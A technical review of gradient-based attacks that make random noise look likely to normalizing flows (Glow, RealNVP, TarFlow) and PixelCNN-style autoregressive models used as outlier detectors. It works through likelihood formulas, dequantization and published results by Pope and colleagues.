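# Gradient attacks that give outliers high likelihood under normalizing flows and autoregressive models

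## Likelihood as a test for unfamiliar images

Normalizing flows and autoregressive models are generative models, which learn from a collection of images and can then produce new ones of the same kind. Unlike most generative models, they can also compute the exact probability they assign to any image, called its likelihood. Researchers have used this likelihood to detect outliers, reasoning that a model trained on photographs of animals should give television static a very low one. But the likelihood is a differentiable function of the pixels, so anyone who has the model can calculate which changes to the static would raise it. A likelihood-raising attack makes such changes step by step until the model gives the static a likelihood as high as a photograph's.

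A density model assigns each image x a number p(x), its likelihood. The likelihoods of all possible images must sum to one, or integrate to one if pixel values are continuous. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the likelihood of the training images. Since the total is fixed, raising the likelihood of those images lowers it elsewhere, and the detector relies on the hope that it falls for images of other kinds. Ordinary training includes no such images, so it doesn't test whether their likelihood falls.

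A detector built from the model rejects every image whose likelihood falls below a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to score some normal images held back from training and choose the value that, say, 5% of them fall below. A higher threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more normal images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. In their account, the density model screens inputs to a classifier, so that the classifier doesn't label any input from a region where it probably saw too few examples to be reliable. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, name medical imaging as a field where such a detector could flag anomalies and where an attack on it could lead to a false diagnosis.

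A likelihood test is attractive because it doesn't require examples of outliers. A classifier that separates normal from abnormal images must see abnormal ones in training, which Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) point out in *WAIC, but Why?* is a severe flaw when anomalies are rare or when an adversary will invent them. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) also argues that images outside the training distribution so outnumber those inside it that collecting and labelling enough of them is infeasible.

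Normalizing flows and autoregressive models both give exact likelihoods, each with its own formula. Some other generative models cannot be used directly for this test. A generative adversarial network has no tractable likelihood, and a variational autoencoder gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists.

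### The two likelihood formulas

A normalizing flow maps an image x to a latent vector z = f(x) of the same length, using an invertible function f. The designer fixes a simple distribution for z, the base density g, which is nearly always a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every latent value with respect to every pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x, f maps an interval of width 1 to an interval of width 2. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at x is twice the base density at f(x). The second part of the formula, the log-determinant term, is the logarithm of that factor. Pope and colleagues write the same formula with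 f running from latent vector to image, which turns the plus sign into a minus.

For a small colour image the Jacobian has more than nine million entries, and a general determinant of that size is too slow to compute for every training image. Designers therefore build f from steps whose determinants are quick to compute. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) introduced RealNVP, which stacks affine coupling layers. Each layer copies half of the values unchanged, feeds that half to a neural network, and uses the network's output to scale and shift the other half. Subtracting the shift and then dividing by the scale inverts the layer, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) adds a learned rescaling of each channel and a learned, invertible mixing of the channels between the coupling layers.

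An autoregressive model has no latent vector. It puts the pixel values in a fixed order and multiplies one conditional probability per value, which for an image of 3,072 values gives

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x₃₀₇₂ | x₁, …, x₃₀₇₁)

This factorization is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution. The only approximation comes from the neural network that computes the factors.

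*Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) introduced PixelCNN, which goes through an image row by row and predicts each value as a choice among 256 options. A follow-up the same year, *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders*, describes how masks on the network's filters enforce this order by blocking everything except the pixels above and to the left. *PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) replaces the 256 separate options with a mixture of smooth bell-shaped curves, cut into 256 bins. The original PixelCNN has to learn during training that values such as 127 and 128 are neighbours. All these models are slow to generate a new image because each value depends on the ones before it, but they can score an existing image quickly because its values are already known and the network can compute all the factors at once.

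### Bits per dimension and dequantization

Raw likelihoods of images are absurdly small numbers, so the literature reports bits per dimension: the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower means more likely. A 32 by 32 colour image, the format of the much-used CIFAR-10 collection of animal and vehicle photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose a program returns a log-likelihood of −7,376 in natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives −10,641 bits, and 10,641 divided by 3,072 is 3.46 bits per dimension. (If the program works with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one must add 8 to get back to the 0 to 255 scale.)

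A uniform distribution over 8-bit images with 3,072 dimensions gives each of the 256³⁰⁷² possible images a probability of 2⁻²⁴⁵⁷⁶, which is exactly 8 bits per dimension. An image that scores above 8 is therefore less likely under the model than under the uniform distribution. A difference of only 1 bit per dimension is a factor of 2³⁰⁷² in likelihood, or roughly 1 followed by 925 zeros. In the table of CIFAR-10 results in Salimans and colleagues, RealNVP scores 3.49, the original PixelCNN 3.14 and PixelCNN++ 2.92, so the improvement from RealNVP to PixelCNN++ is little more than half a bit per dimension.

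With a suitable coding scheme, a model that averages 3.46 bits per dimension could losslessly compress a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 bytes to about 1,330.

For a flow, that reading depends on a precaution during training. A flow outputs a density, which has no upper limit, so its bits per dimension can fall below zero, unlike those of PixelCNN, which outputs probabilities no greater than one. Image files hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a continuous model fitted directly to them can raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating density at those numbers. For example, a model might spread the probability for one pixel value evenly over 256 intervals, one around each whole number. With intervals of width 1, the density is 1/256, which gives a score of 8 bits. At width 1/1,024, the density at the whole numbers is 4, which gives −2 bits. Each further halving of the width removes another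 bit, on test images as well as training images, and the gain reflects only that pixel values are integers.

The standard remedy is dequantization: during training and scoring one adds to each pixel value a random number between 0 and 1. A narrow spike then catches the noisy value only rarely, and the incentive to build spikes disappears. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, show that the noise also puts flows and discrete models on a common scale. Let q be the flow's density, u the noise, and Q(x) the total probability that q places on the noisy versions of the whole-number image x. Because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality),

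average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x) ≤ 0

So a flow's average score on noisy images is a lower bound on the log-probability of a proper discrete model. A loose bound can make the score worse. When Salimans and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++ as a continuous model on dequantized images, its score on CIFAR-10 worsened from 2.92 to 3.11 bits per dimension.

The upper bound of zero applies to the average over the noise, but q can still be arbitrarily large at any single point. An attacker who optimizes real-valued pixels evaluates q at single points, so the bound does not limit the attack.

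### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

The threshold test fails on some ordinary images even without an attack. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and scored the test images of SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, along with a plain grey image and random noise. Each total in the last column is the value in the middle column times 3,072.

| Images scored by Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | Total bits |
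|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 | 10,402 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| SVHN, test images | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| Constant grey | 0.589 | 1,809 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 48,455 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns higher likelihood to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs, by about one bit per dimension. The SVHN histogram as a whole is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few unusual images do not explain the difference in averages. Any threshold loose enough to accept ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs will also accept most of the house numbers. Blank grey images receive the highest likelihood of all. Choi and colleagues independently found the same reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, also with Glow.

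The pattern recurs across datasets and models. After training on FashionMNIST, small grey-scale pictures of clothing, Glow gave 2.958 bits per dimension to new clothing and 1.833 to handwritten digits, so the digits had the higher likelihood. After training on celebrity faces or ImageNet, it again gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same behaviour in RealNVP, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap. SVHN had the higher likelihood at every stage of training, so stopping early would not have helped. When Glow is trained on SVHN instead, it gives CIFAR-10 the lower likelihood, as one would want.

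Their explanation is mostly about contrast. The average pixel values of the two collections are close, but SVHN's values vary less around the average, so SVHN in effect "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They used a version of Glow whose log-determinant term is the same for every image, and approximated its log-likelihood by a second-order expansion around the shared mean. The expansion gives SVHN the higher likelihood for practically any setting of the model's parameters. They call the approximation crude, and it assumes equal means, but they tested and confirmed its prediction that pulling an image's pixel values towards mid-grey raises the image's likelihood, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN alike. Someone with no access to the model can therefore raise an image's likelihood by lowering its contrast.

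Because a CIFAR-10 model already accepts unmodified images of house numbers, getting one past it doesn't demonstrate an attacker's skill. A more informative test starts from an outlier that the detector rejects. In the table above, that is random noise, which scores nearly twice as badly as blind guessing.

### Density and the typical set

The threshold would have a second weakness even with a perfect model. In high dimensions, a distribution's densest point can lie where samples almost never fall.

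The base density for a flow on CIFAR-10 is usually the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions. This density is highest at the origin and falls steadily with distance. The squared distance of a random draw from the origin is a sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian values, each with mean 1, so it averages 3,072, and the distance itself is about √3,072, or 55.4. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, and about 99.7% of draws land between 53.3 and 57.6. Few draws land near the origin because there is very little volume there. The volume of a thin shell grows with the 3,071st power of its radius, and up to a radius of about 55 that growth outweighs the fall in density. The shell that holds nearly all the draws is called the distribution's typical set.

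The origin lies outside the typical shell but has a higher likelihood than every point in it. The log-density at distance r is lower than at the origin by r²/2, which is 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, at the typical radius. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods will therefore accept the origin and every other point between it and the shell. Choi and colleagues make this argument against the one-sided threshold, and it leads to typicality tests, which reject scores that are too high as well as too low.

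It is less clear how well this geometry describes a trained flow. Choi and colleagues found that Glow maps images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and a celebrity face dataset to mean distances of 42 to 54 from the origin, so even the training distribution falls short of the theoretical 55.4. They also infer from SVHN's high likelihood that Glow maps house numbers closer to the origin, but this ignores the log-determinant term in the likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues separated that term from the base density, SVHN's base density was slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, and its higher likelihood came from the log-determinant.

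Duarte and colleagues conclude that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good outlier detection. One reason is the change-of-variables formula. Re-encoding every image with an invertible function preserves the probability of any set of images, but it multiplies the density at each image by a factor that can differ between images. Which of two images has the higher density can therefore depend on how the images are encoded.

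### What the attacker knows and may change

Most experiments on these models assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture and trained parameters and can compute the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to every pixel value. Pope and colleagues use that gradient both to lower and to raise likelihood. To lower it, they start from a normal image and search for a small change that makes the model score it as an outlier. To raise it, they start from an outlier, in their case an image of uniform random noise, and increase its likelihood to the level of normal images. An attacker without the parameters can still train a similar model, attack that one, and hope the result transfers to the original.

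An attacker does not need to know the threshold of a one-sided test, because a higher likelihood never hurts the attack. If the test also rejected likelihoods that are too high, the attacker would have to keep the likelihood within a range.

A perturbation budget, written epsilon, limits how much each pixel value may change. Attackers usually search within this limit using projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one. Pope and colleagues use budgets of up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale in their attacks on CIFAR-10 models. A change of that size leaves static looking like static, so the high likelihood can't be justified by saying that the attack turned the outlier into a real photograph.

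Choi and colleagues object that no such limit exists in practice, since anyone who submits an image to a deployed system can submit anything. The only remaining bound is the pixel range, 0 to 255. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* claims, based on its own attack, that an attacker can manipulate Glow's negative log-likelihood arbitrarily. Removing the limit gives the attacker more freedom but makes a successful attack weaker evidence, because someone now has to look at the final image and judge whether it is still an outlier.

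Saving the image in a file format that stores whole numbers can also weaken an attack, because it rounds the pixel values the attacker optimized. Fresh dequantization noise can have the same effect, because the detector then scores a slightly different point from the one the attacker optimized.

To bring the random noise in the table from 15.773 bits per dimension down to the 3.464 of a CIFAR-10 test image, an attacker has to cut an average of 12.3 bits on each of the 3,072 values, or close to 38,000 bits in all.

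## Raising the likelihood of noise under normalizing flows

In 2019, Pope and colleagues tried to make random noise as likely as ordinary images by changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. They adapted projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image classifiers, by replacing the classifier's loss with the flow's log-likelihood. Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, they moved one noise image from 11 bits per dimension to 4.2, compared with an average of 3.4 for ordinary test images.

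### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Anyone who trains a flow already computes the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same software to differentiate the same quantity with respect to the pixels. With the standard Gaussian written out for an image of D values, the flow's log-likelihood is

log p(x) = −½ ‖f(x)‖² + log |det J(x)| − (D/2) log 2π

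and its gradient is

∇ log p(x) = −J(x)ᵀ f(x) + ∇ log |det J(x)|

The −J(x)ᵀ f(x) term moves the latent vector toward the origin, where the base density is highest. The log-determinant term moves the input toward regions where the flow stretches volume more. These two terms often conflict, because a change that shrinks the latent values can also shrink the volume factor.

A flow for images of only two pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Let a single coupling layer copy the first value and multiply the second by a scale factor that depends on the first:

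z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ · exp(x₁)

The log-determinant is the logarithm of the scale factor, which is x₁. Leaving out the constant,

log p(x) = −½ (x₁² + x₂² exp(2x₁)) + x₁

At the point (0, 2), the log-likelihood is −2 and its gradient is (−3, −2). Both entries are negative, so the attacker lowers both values, say by 0.1. At the new point, (−0.1, 1.9), the log-likelihood is −1.58. The gain is 0.42 nats, less than the 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5 nats predicted from the gradient, because the gradient changes along the way. The log base density rises by 0.52 and the log-determinant falls by 0.10. The layer copies the first pixel unchanged, but the likelihood is more sensitive to it than to the second pixel because the first sets the scale of the second.

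Glow stacks many such layers, so one pixel can influence the scale of many latent values. Automatic differentiation still computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a training step on a single image.

### The search

The attack then runs as follows.

1. Choose a start image x₀, for example by drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and set x = x₀.
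2. Compute log p(x) and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a value now lies more than ε from where it started, move it back to the edge of that range.
5. Clip all values to the range 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2 until the step limit, and keep the best-scoring image found on the way.

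With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. A likelihood-lowering attack follows the same procedure but starts from a photograph and reverses the direction in step 3.

Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient. If each value can change by at most α and the gradient stays roughly constant over the step, moving every value by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign gives the largest gain. The predicted gain is α times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Ignoring the gradient's size also helps because a flow's scores can change by a few bits per dimension around one image and by thousands around another. A step proportional to the gradient could be negligible for the first image and far too long for the second.

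Adam, an optimizer widely used to train neural networks, is the usual alternative to signed steps. It keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Its first step is nearly identical to a signed step. After that, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign continues at nearly full speed, while a pixel whose gradient keeps flipping sign slows down because the positive and negative values cancel in the average. Signed steps of a fixed size would keep jumping back and forth across the best value, so Adam is better suited to long searches without a budget. Under a small budget, many pixel values end up at the edge of their range anyway, so signed steps are sufficient and simpler.

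An attacker can allow for the detector's fresh dequantization noise by averaging the gradient over several draws of it at every step, which takes one extra pass per draw. The search then raises the score that the detector will produce on average for a new draw. Averaging also stops the search from settling on a narrow spike in the density. By the inequality for dequantized images, a whole-number image cannot average below zero bits per dimension, so a negative average points to an error in the program.

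Rounding the final image to whole numbers moves each value by at most half a level, but it changes thousands of jointly tuned values at once. To know the effect, one must round the image and score it again with new noise. If the start image and the budget are whole numbers, rounding cannot push a value outside the budget. If the step size is also a whole number, signed steps keep every value whole, so no rounding is needed.

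Pope and colleagues used the signed form. They give the number of steps but not the step size, and they don't mention averaging over the noise or rounding the result. The image that scored 4.2 may therefore have fractional pixel values, and rounding them to save the image to a file might make the score somewhat worse.

### Static under Glow

The experiments that raise likelihood start from uniform random noise over the full pixel range and run for 100 steps. Pope and colleagues show results for two Glow models with the default settings of the public implementation, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on LSUN Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. For each model, they show a noise image at several budgets with its score. They write that at a budget of 8, the likelihood values are "on-par" with those of in-distribution samples.

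The drop from 11 to 4.2 appears in the paper's overview figure. Pope and colleagues do not state the budget for that image, but 8 is most likely, since they use that budget for the photograph beside it. The improvement of 6.8 bits per dimension comes to about 20,900 bits over 3,072 values, give or take 1,700 because the figure shows the starting score only as a whole number. The attack therefore multiplied the model's density at the image by roughly 1 followed by 6,300 zeros.

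The attack closed about nine tenths of the 7.6 bits per dimension between 11 and the test average of 3.4. The remaining 0.8 bits per dimension add up to some 2,500 bits for the image, so the model assigns the attacked noise a far lower likelihood than an average photograph. "On-par" is too strong if it means equal to the average.

A detector compares an image's score with a threshold, not with the average. Whether 4.2 passes therefore depends on how widely the scores of ordinary photographs vary around 3.4, which Pope and colleagues do not report. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a detector that rejects the highest-scoring 5% of ordinary images has its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average, and a score of 4.2 passes if the standard deviation is more than 0.49.

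In the same figure, an unmodified photograph of a frog scores 1.6, which is 1.8 below the average. If the standard deviation were 0.49, fewer than one image in 8,000 would score that low, so the real spread is probably wider and the attacked noise would probably get through. This is indirect evidence at best, because Pope and colleagues may have chosen the frog for its low score, and a few very smooth photographs could stretch the distribution on the low side only.

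*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports that a flow assigns high likelihood to all smooth, structured images, whatever their subject, but not to noisy versions of its own training images. An attack with a budget of 8, however, can't raise the likelihood of static by making it smooth. Two neighbouring values in uniform static differ by 85 levels on average, and the attack can reduce any such difference by at most 16. If the budget was indeed 8, the attacked image is still about as rough as before, yet the flow gives it a score near that of a photograph.

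The result also depends on the starting score. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues scored random noise at 15.773 bits per dimension, nearly 5 bits worse than the 11 here. An attack that gained the same 6.8 bits on that model would end at about 9, which is still worse than the 8 bits of a uniform distribution and far from passing any reasonable threshold. The gain could differ between the two models, though, and a model that gives noise a lower likelihood may also have steeper gradients for the attacker to follow. One example doesn't show how the result would change with another training run.

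The evidence for the raising attack consists of examples like this one. Pope and colleagues don't report an average over many noise images or how many would pass a given threshold. A single noise image is more representative than a single photograph would be, since uniform noise images have very similar statistics and presumably start from similar scores, but we still can't tell from it how often 100 steps are enough.

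The paper also lacks a suitable control for the raising attack. Pope and colleagues did test random noise, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, but they seem to have added it to photographs, judging by the figures in which a budget of zero means an unmodified photograph. That test shows how much of the damage to a photograph comes from noise as such. A matching control would add random changes of up to 8 levels to static and score the result. This should produce almost no improvement, because the result is still static, and a measured value near 11 would have confirmed that the gain comes from following the gradient.

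Pope and colleagues write that Glow and RealNVP are both extremely sensitive to both types of attack. This sentence appears in the abstracts of the 2019 preprint and the version published at the 2020 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics. But the preprint, including its appendix, reports results only for the lowering attack on RealNVP, not the raising attack. The two models share their basic coupling layers, so it would be surprising if RealNVP resisted the raising attack.

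### Photographs under the lowering attack

The systematic measurements are of the attack that lowers likelihood. For Glow, Pope and colleagues averaged the scores over 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after 32 steps, and over 1,200 bedroom images after 40 steps. The values below are for models trained on unmodified images, but the paper also covers retraining on attacked images as a defence.

| Budget | Glow on CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | Glow on LSUN Bedroom, bits per dimension |
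|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |
| 16 | not reported | 35.8 |
| 32 | not reported | 36.4 |

Changing pixel values by one level in 255 is invisible, yet it can lower the log-likelihood of the average CIFAR-10 photograph by 2.9 bits per dimension, or about 8,900 bits in total. With a change of two levels, the photographs average 14 bits per dimension, a lower likelihood than unmodified noise, which averages 11. So with a budget of 2, an attacker can make the model rank photographs below noise, and the attack that raises likelihood brings noise nearly to the level of ordinary photographs.

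The table's values in the millions, which make the lowering attack look far stronger, are a poor guide to how far the same budget could raise the likelihood of noise. A score of 11 bits per dimension can improve by at most 11 before the average over dequantization noise reaches its limit of zero, but it can worsen indefinitely because the base density keeps falling as the latent vector moves away from the origin.

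The largest of those values is also unreliable. Pope and colleagues found that Glow's scores on CIFAR-10 varied between evaluations at budgets of 8 and above, but negligibly at smaller budgets. They traced the variation to the dequantization noise and the random starting values of the rotation matrices that mix the channels. Computing the determinant through a different factorization of these matrices, an option that is off by default in the public Glow code, made the scores more stable. They saw values as high as 10¹⁶. One score of that size among 10,000 images would raise the average far above the 2 million in the table, so it must come from a different run.

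Pope and colleagues considered the instability irrelevant to whether attacks exist. That is fair for the lowering attack, since a score of 320 at a budget of 4 is already very bad. The average at a budget of 8 must also depend heavily on a minority of extreme images. The frog that starts at 1.6 ends at 150 with that budget, a bad score but more than ten thousand times smaller than the average. Pope and colleagues do not discuss whether the instability also affects noise images whose likelihood the attack has raised. They describe it as a problem of strong attacks at budgets of 8 and above, and their "on-par" remark concerns a budget of 8. Scoring the same attacked noise image repeatedly would show whether its score is unstable too.

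The RealNVP experiments used two models, one trained on LSUN Bedroom and the other on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They varied the number of steps but kept the budget at 8, which the paper attributes to limited computing power.

| Change to the photographs | RealNVP on CelebA, bits per dimension | RealNVP on LSUN Bedroom, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Random noise | 5.8 | 4.8 |
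| 10 attack steps | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| 20 attack steps | 17.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 attack steps | 24.9 | 19.8 |

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. Random noise, used as a control, makes the faces 2.9 bits per dimension worse, while 50 steps of the attack make them 22 bits per dimension worse, between seven and eight times as much. For bedrooms the ratio is about eight.

Neither column has levelled off. Between 20 and 50 steps the scores worsen by another 7.0 and 5.4 bits per dimension, so a longer attack would very likely have worsened them further. The number of steps can limit a result as much as the budget does, so it matters in any such experiment whether the search had finished. Pope and colleagues gave the raising attack 100 steps, more than any of their lowering attacks on fully trained models, but they do not show how its score changed from step to step.

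### TarFlow and other recent flows

Glow and RealNVP are old models. Interest in normalizing flows declined around 2021 to 2022 because of the success of diffusion models and transformers, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field. Interest revived with TarFlow, a flow built from transformers (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*), and its higher-resolution successor, STARFlow. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a likelihood-raising attack on either model.

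The attack itself would need little adaptation for TarFlow. The model cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of blocks. In each block, a transformer goes through the patches in order and predicts a shift μ and a log-scale α for each patch from the patches before it. The block then computes

new patch = (old patch − μ) × exp(−α)

and the following block works through the patches in reverse order. The first patch in each block passes through unchanged. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared length of the final latent vector plus the sum of all the α values. When the model scores an existing image, every patch is already known, so each block can process all of them in parallel and the attacker gets the gradient in one backward pass, as with Glow.

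Zhai and colleagues already use this gradient to produce better pictures. They train TarFlow on images with added Gaussian noise, and its samples therefore come out noisy. To clean a sample y, they compute

x = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

where σ is the standard deviation of the training noise. This is a single step of gradient ascent on the likelihood, taken on the pixels: the core of the raising attack without the sign and without a budget. The formula, known as Tweedie's formula, holds exactly when p is the true density of the noisy images. In that case the right-hand side is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each of them is.

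If a flow had learned that density perfectly, one such step from static would land on a mixture of training images, something like a photograph, which would no longer count as an outlier. Zhai and colleagues report good results for their cleaning step, which suggests that TarFlow's gradients are roughly right near its own samples. But static lies far outside the region that the noisy training images cover, and training does not check the gradients there. An attack that raises the likelihood of static under TarFlow would show whether those gradients still lead toward photographs or toward noise with high likelihood.

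TarFlow was the first model to average below 3 bits per dimension on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. However, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* explains that the training objective does not determine which other images get a high likelihood. Depending on their architectures, two flows can score equally well on the training images but give high likelihoods to completely different images outside the training set. TarFlow's transformers process patches in sequence, while Glow's coupling layers use convolutions, so results from one could fail to hold for the other.

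Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to choose between two versions of the model. To measure likelihood, Zhai and colleagues train with the usual dequantization noise, whose standard deviation is about 0.3 of a pixel level. For image quality, they use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of around 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 6.4 levels, which is close to the budget of 8 in the Glow experiments. Training noise of this size smooths the density over about the distance the attacker can search, which might make the attack harder, so a result for one version would not show whether the attack works on the other.

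The exponential in TarFlow's formula can also overflow. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026), which adapts both models to molecules, notes that this happens once α reaches about 88 in magnitude. STARFlow prevents it by limiting the network's output before it becomes a scale factor. An attack moves toward inputs unlike the training data, where extreme values of α are more likely, so the search program should discard any image whose score is infinite or undefined instead of counting it as a success.

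STARFlow poses a further difficulty for image detectors because its text-to-image form models the compressed codes of a separately trained autoencoder. The same work on molecules leaves the autoencoder out because it would make the likelihood inexact. An attacker could still differentiate through the encoder to raise the density of an image's code, but that density is a different quantity from the exact pixel likelihood that Glow computes.

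Flow matching is another way to train a flow. A network learns a velocity for every point and time, and a differential equation with these velocities carries samples from Gaussian noise to the data. To score an input, the program follows the equation back to the Gaussian and adds up the changes in volume along the path. The attacker has to differentiate through all the network evaluations on that path, so each attack step takes more compute than with Glow.

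Recent work still uses likelihood thresholds based on such models. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector for queries meant to copy an energy network's intrusion-detection system. The detector sets its accepted likelihood range from legitimate queries and flags queries that fall below it. The inputs are network-traffic data rather than images, but because the detector flags only low likelihoods, an attack that raises likelihood could exploit it. Unlike someone modifying static, the attacker would also have to ensure that the changed query still extracts useful information from the system.

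## Raising the likelihood of images under autoregressive models

For Glow, automatic differentiation returns the complete gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the pixels. For an autoregressive model, whether the gradient is complete depends on how the network's last layer represents pixel values. The original PixelCNN treats each value as one of 256 separate options, so part of the gradient is missing. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tried a gradient search on such a model in *PixelDefend* and found that it mostly made images less likely. PixelCNN++ represents pixel values with smooth curves, which restores the missing part. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) got gradient search to work on a model of that type in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and also got altered photographs past a PixelCNN detector. Both groups started from photographs,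 and there is much less evidence about static.

### The two roles of a pixel value

The log-likelihood of an image is a sum of one term per pixel value. Each value xⱼ appears in its own term, as the value to be predicted, and in the terms of later values, as part of their context. Its derivative therefore has two parts:

∂ log p(x) / ∂xⱼ = ∂ log p(xⱼ | earlier values) / ∂xⱼ + Σ over i > j of ∂ log p(xᵢ | earlier values) / ∂xⱼ

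The likelihood term for xⱼ itself rises when xⱼ moves toward the network's prediction for it. The terms for later values, which depend on xⱼ as context, rise when xⱼ changes in a way that makes those values easier to predict.

In the original PixelCNN, the network turns the earlier values into 256 numbers, f₀ to f₂₅₅, and a softmax converts these into probabilities:

log p(xⱼ = k | earlier values) = f_k − log Σ exp(f_m), summed over m from 0 to 255

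None of these numbers depends on xⱼ. The pixel's value enters its own term only as an index that selects one of them, so that term has no derivative with respect to xⱼ. Jayaram and Thickstun (2021) point out in *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics* that the gradient of such a discrete distribution is not well defined. Software may still return a gradient, because the network accepts fractional values as context, but that gradient includes only the terms in which xⱼ serves as context. It is zero for the last value in the image, which isn't context for any other value.

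A model of just two pixel values shows how misleading the remaining part can be. Suppose the network predicts 128 for the first value and predicts that the second will equal the first. Both predictions follow the logistic curve described in the next subsection, with scales of 2 and 4, so the second is twice as uncertain. The attacker starts from the image (120, 100). Lowering the first value to 119 brings it closer to the second and raises the second value's log-probability by 0.25 nats. It also moves the first value further from 128, which lowers that value's log-probability by 0.49 nats. A softmax gradient includes only the increase, so the attacker lowers the first value and the image's total log-likelihood falls by 0.24 nats. Raising the first value to 121 would have increased the total by 0.23 nats.

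### The logistic curves of PixelCNN++

Salimans and colleagues replaced the softmax mainly to save memory and speed up training. About five of their bell-shaped curves, which are logistic distributions, are enough to predict a pixel value. The probability of a whole number x is the area under the mixture between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5:

P(x) = Σᵢ πᵢ [σ((x + 0.5 − μᵢ) / sᵢ) − σ((x − 0.5 − μᵢ) / sᵢ)], where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

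The network outputs the weight πᵢ, mean μᵢ and scale sᵢ of each curve. The pixel value x is now an ordinary number in the formula, so the pixel's own term has a derivative with respect to x.

Under a single logistic curve with mean 128 and scale 2, a pixel with value 140 has probability σ(6.25) − σ(5.75), or 0.00125. If the attacker moves the pixel to 132, its probability rises to σ(2.25) − σ(1.75), or 0.0527, which is 42 times as high. This move of 8 levels raises the log-probability by 3.7 nats, or 5.4 bits. The gain in log-density, which uses the curve's height at the two values instead of the area under it, is practically the same. The move also changes the predictions for later pixels, so the total gain could be larger or smaller.

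The tails of the curve limit how much such a move can gain. The slope of the logistic log-density is

−(1/s) tanh((x − μ) / 2s)

which never exceeds 1/s in size, so far from the mean the log-density falls in a straight line. A Gaussian's log-density falls with the square of the distance, and its slope keeps growing. The table compares the two for moves of 8 levels toward a mean of 128. The Gaussian has the same standard deviation as the logistic curve, about 3.6 levels.

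| Move | Gain under the logistic, nats | Gain under the Gaussian, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 140 to 132 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 180 to 172 | 4.0 | 29.2 |
| 228 to 220 | 4.0 | 58.4 |

Changing a pixel by 8 levels raises its own term by at most 8/s nats, where s is the logistic scale, no matter how far the pixel is from the network's prediction. The limit is 4 nats at a scale of 2. A logistic curve as wide as the distribution of uniform static has a scale of about 40, which lowers the limit to 0.2 nats. If the network is that uncertain about static, nearly all of the gain has to come from the context terms.

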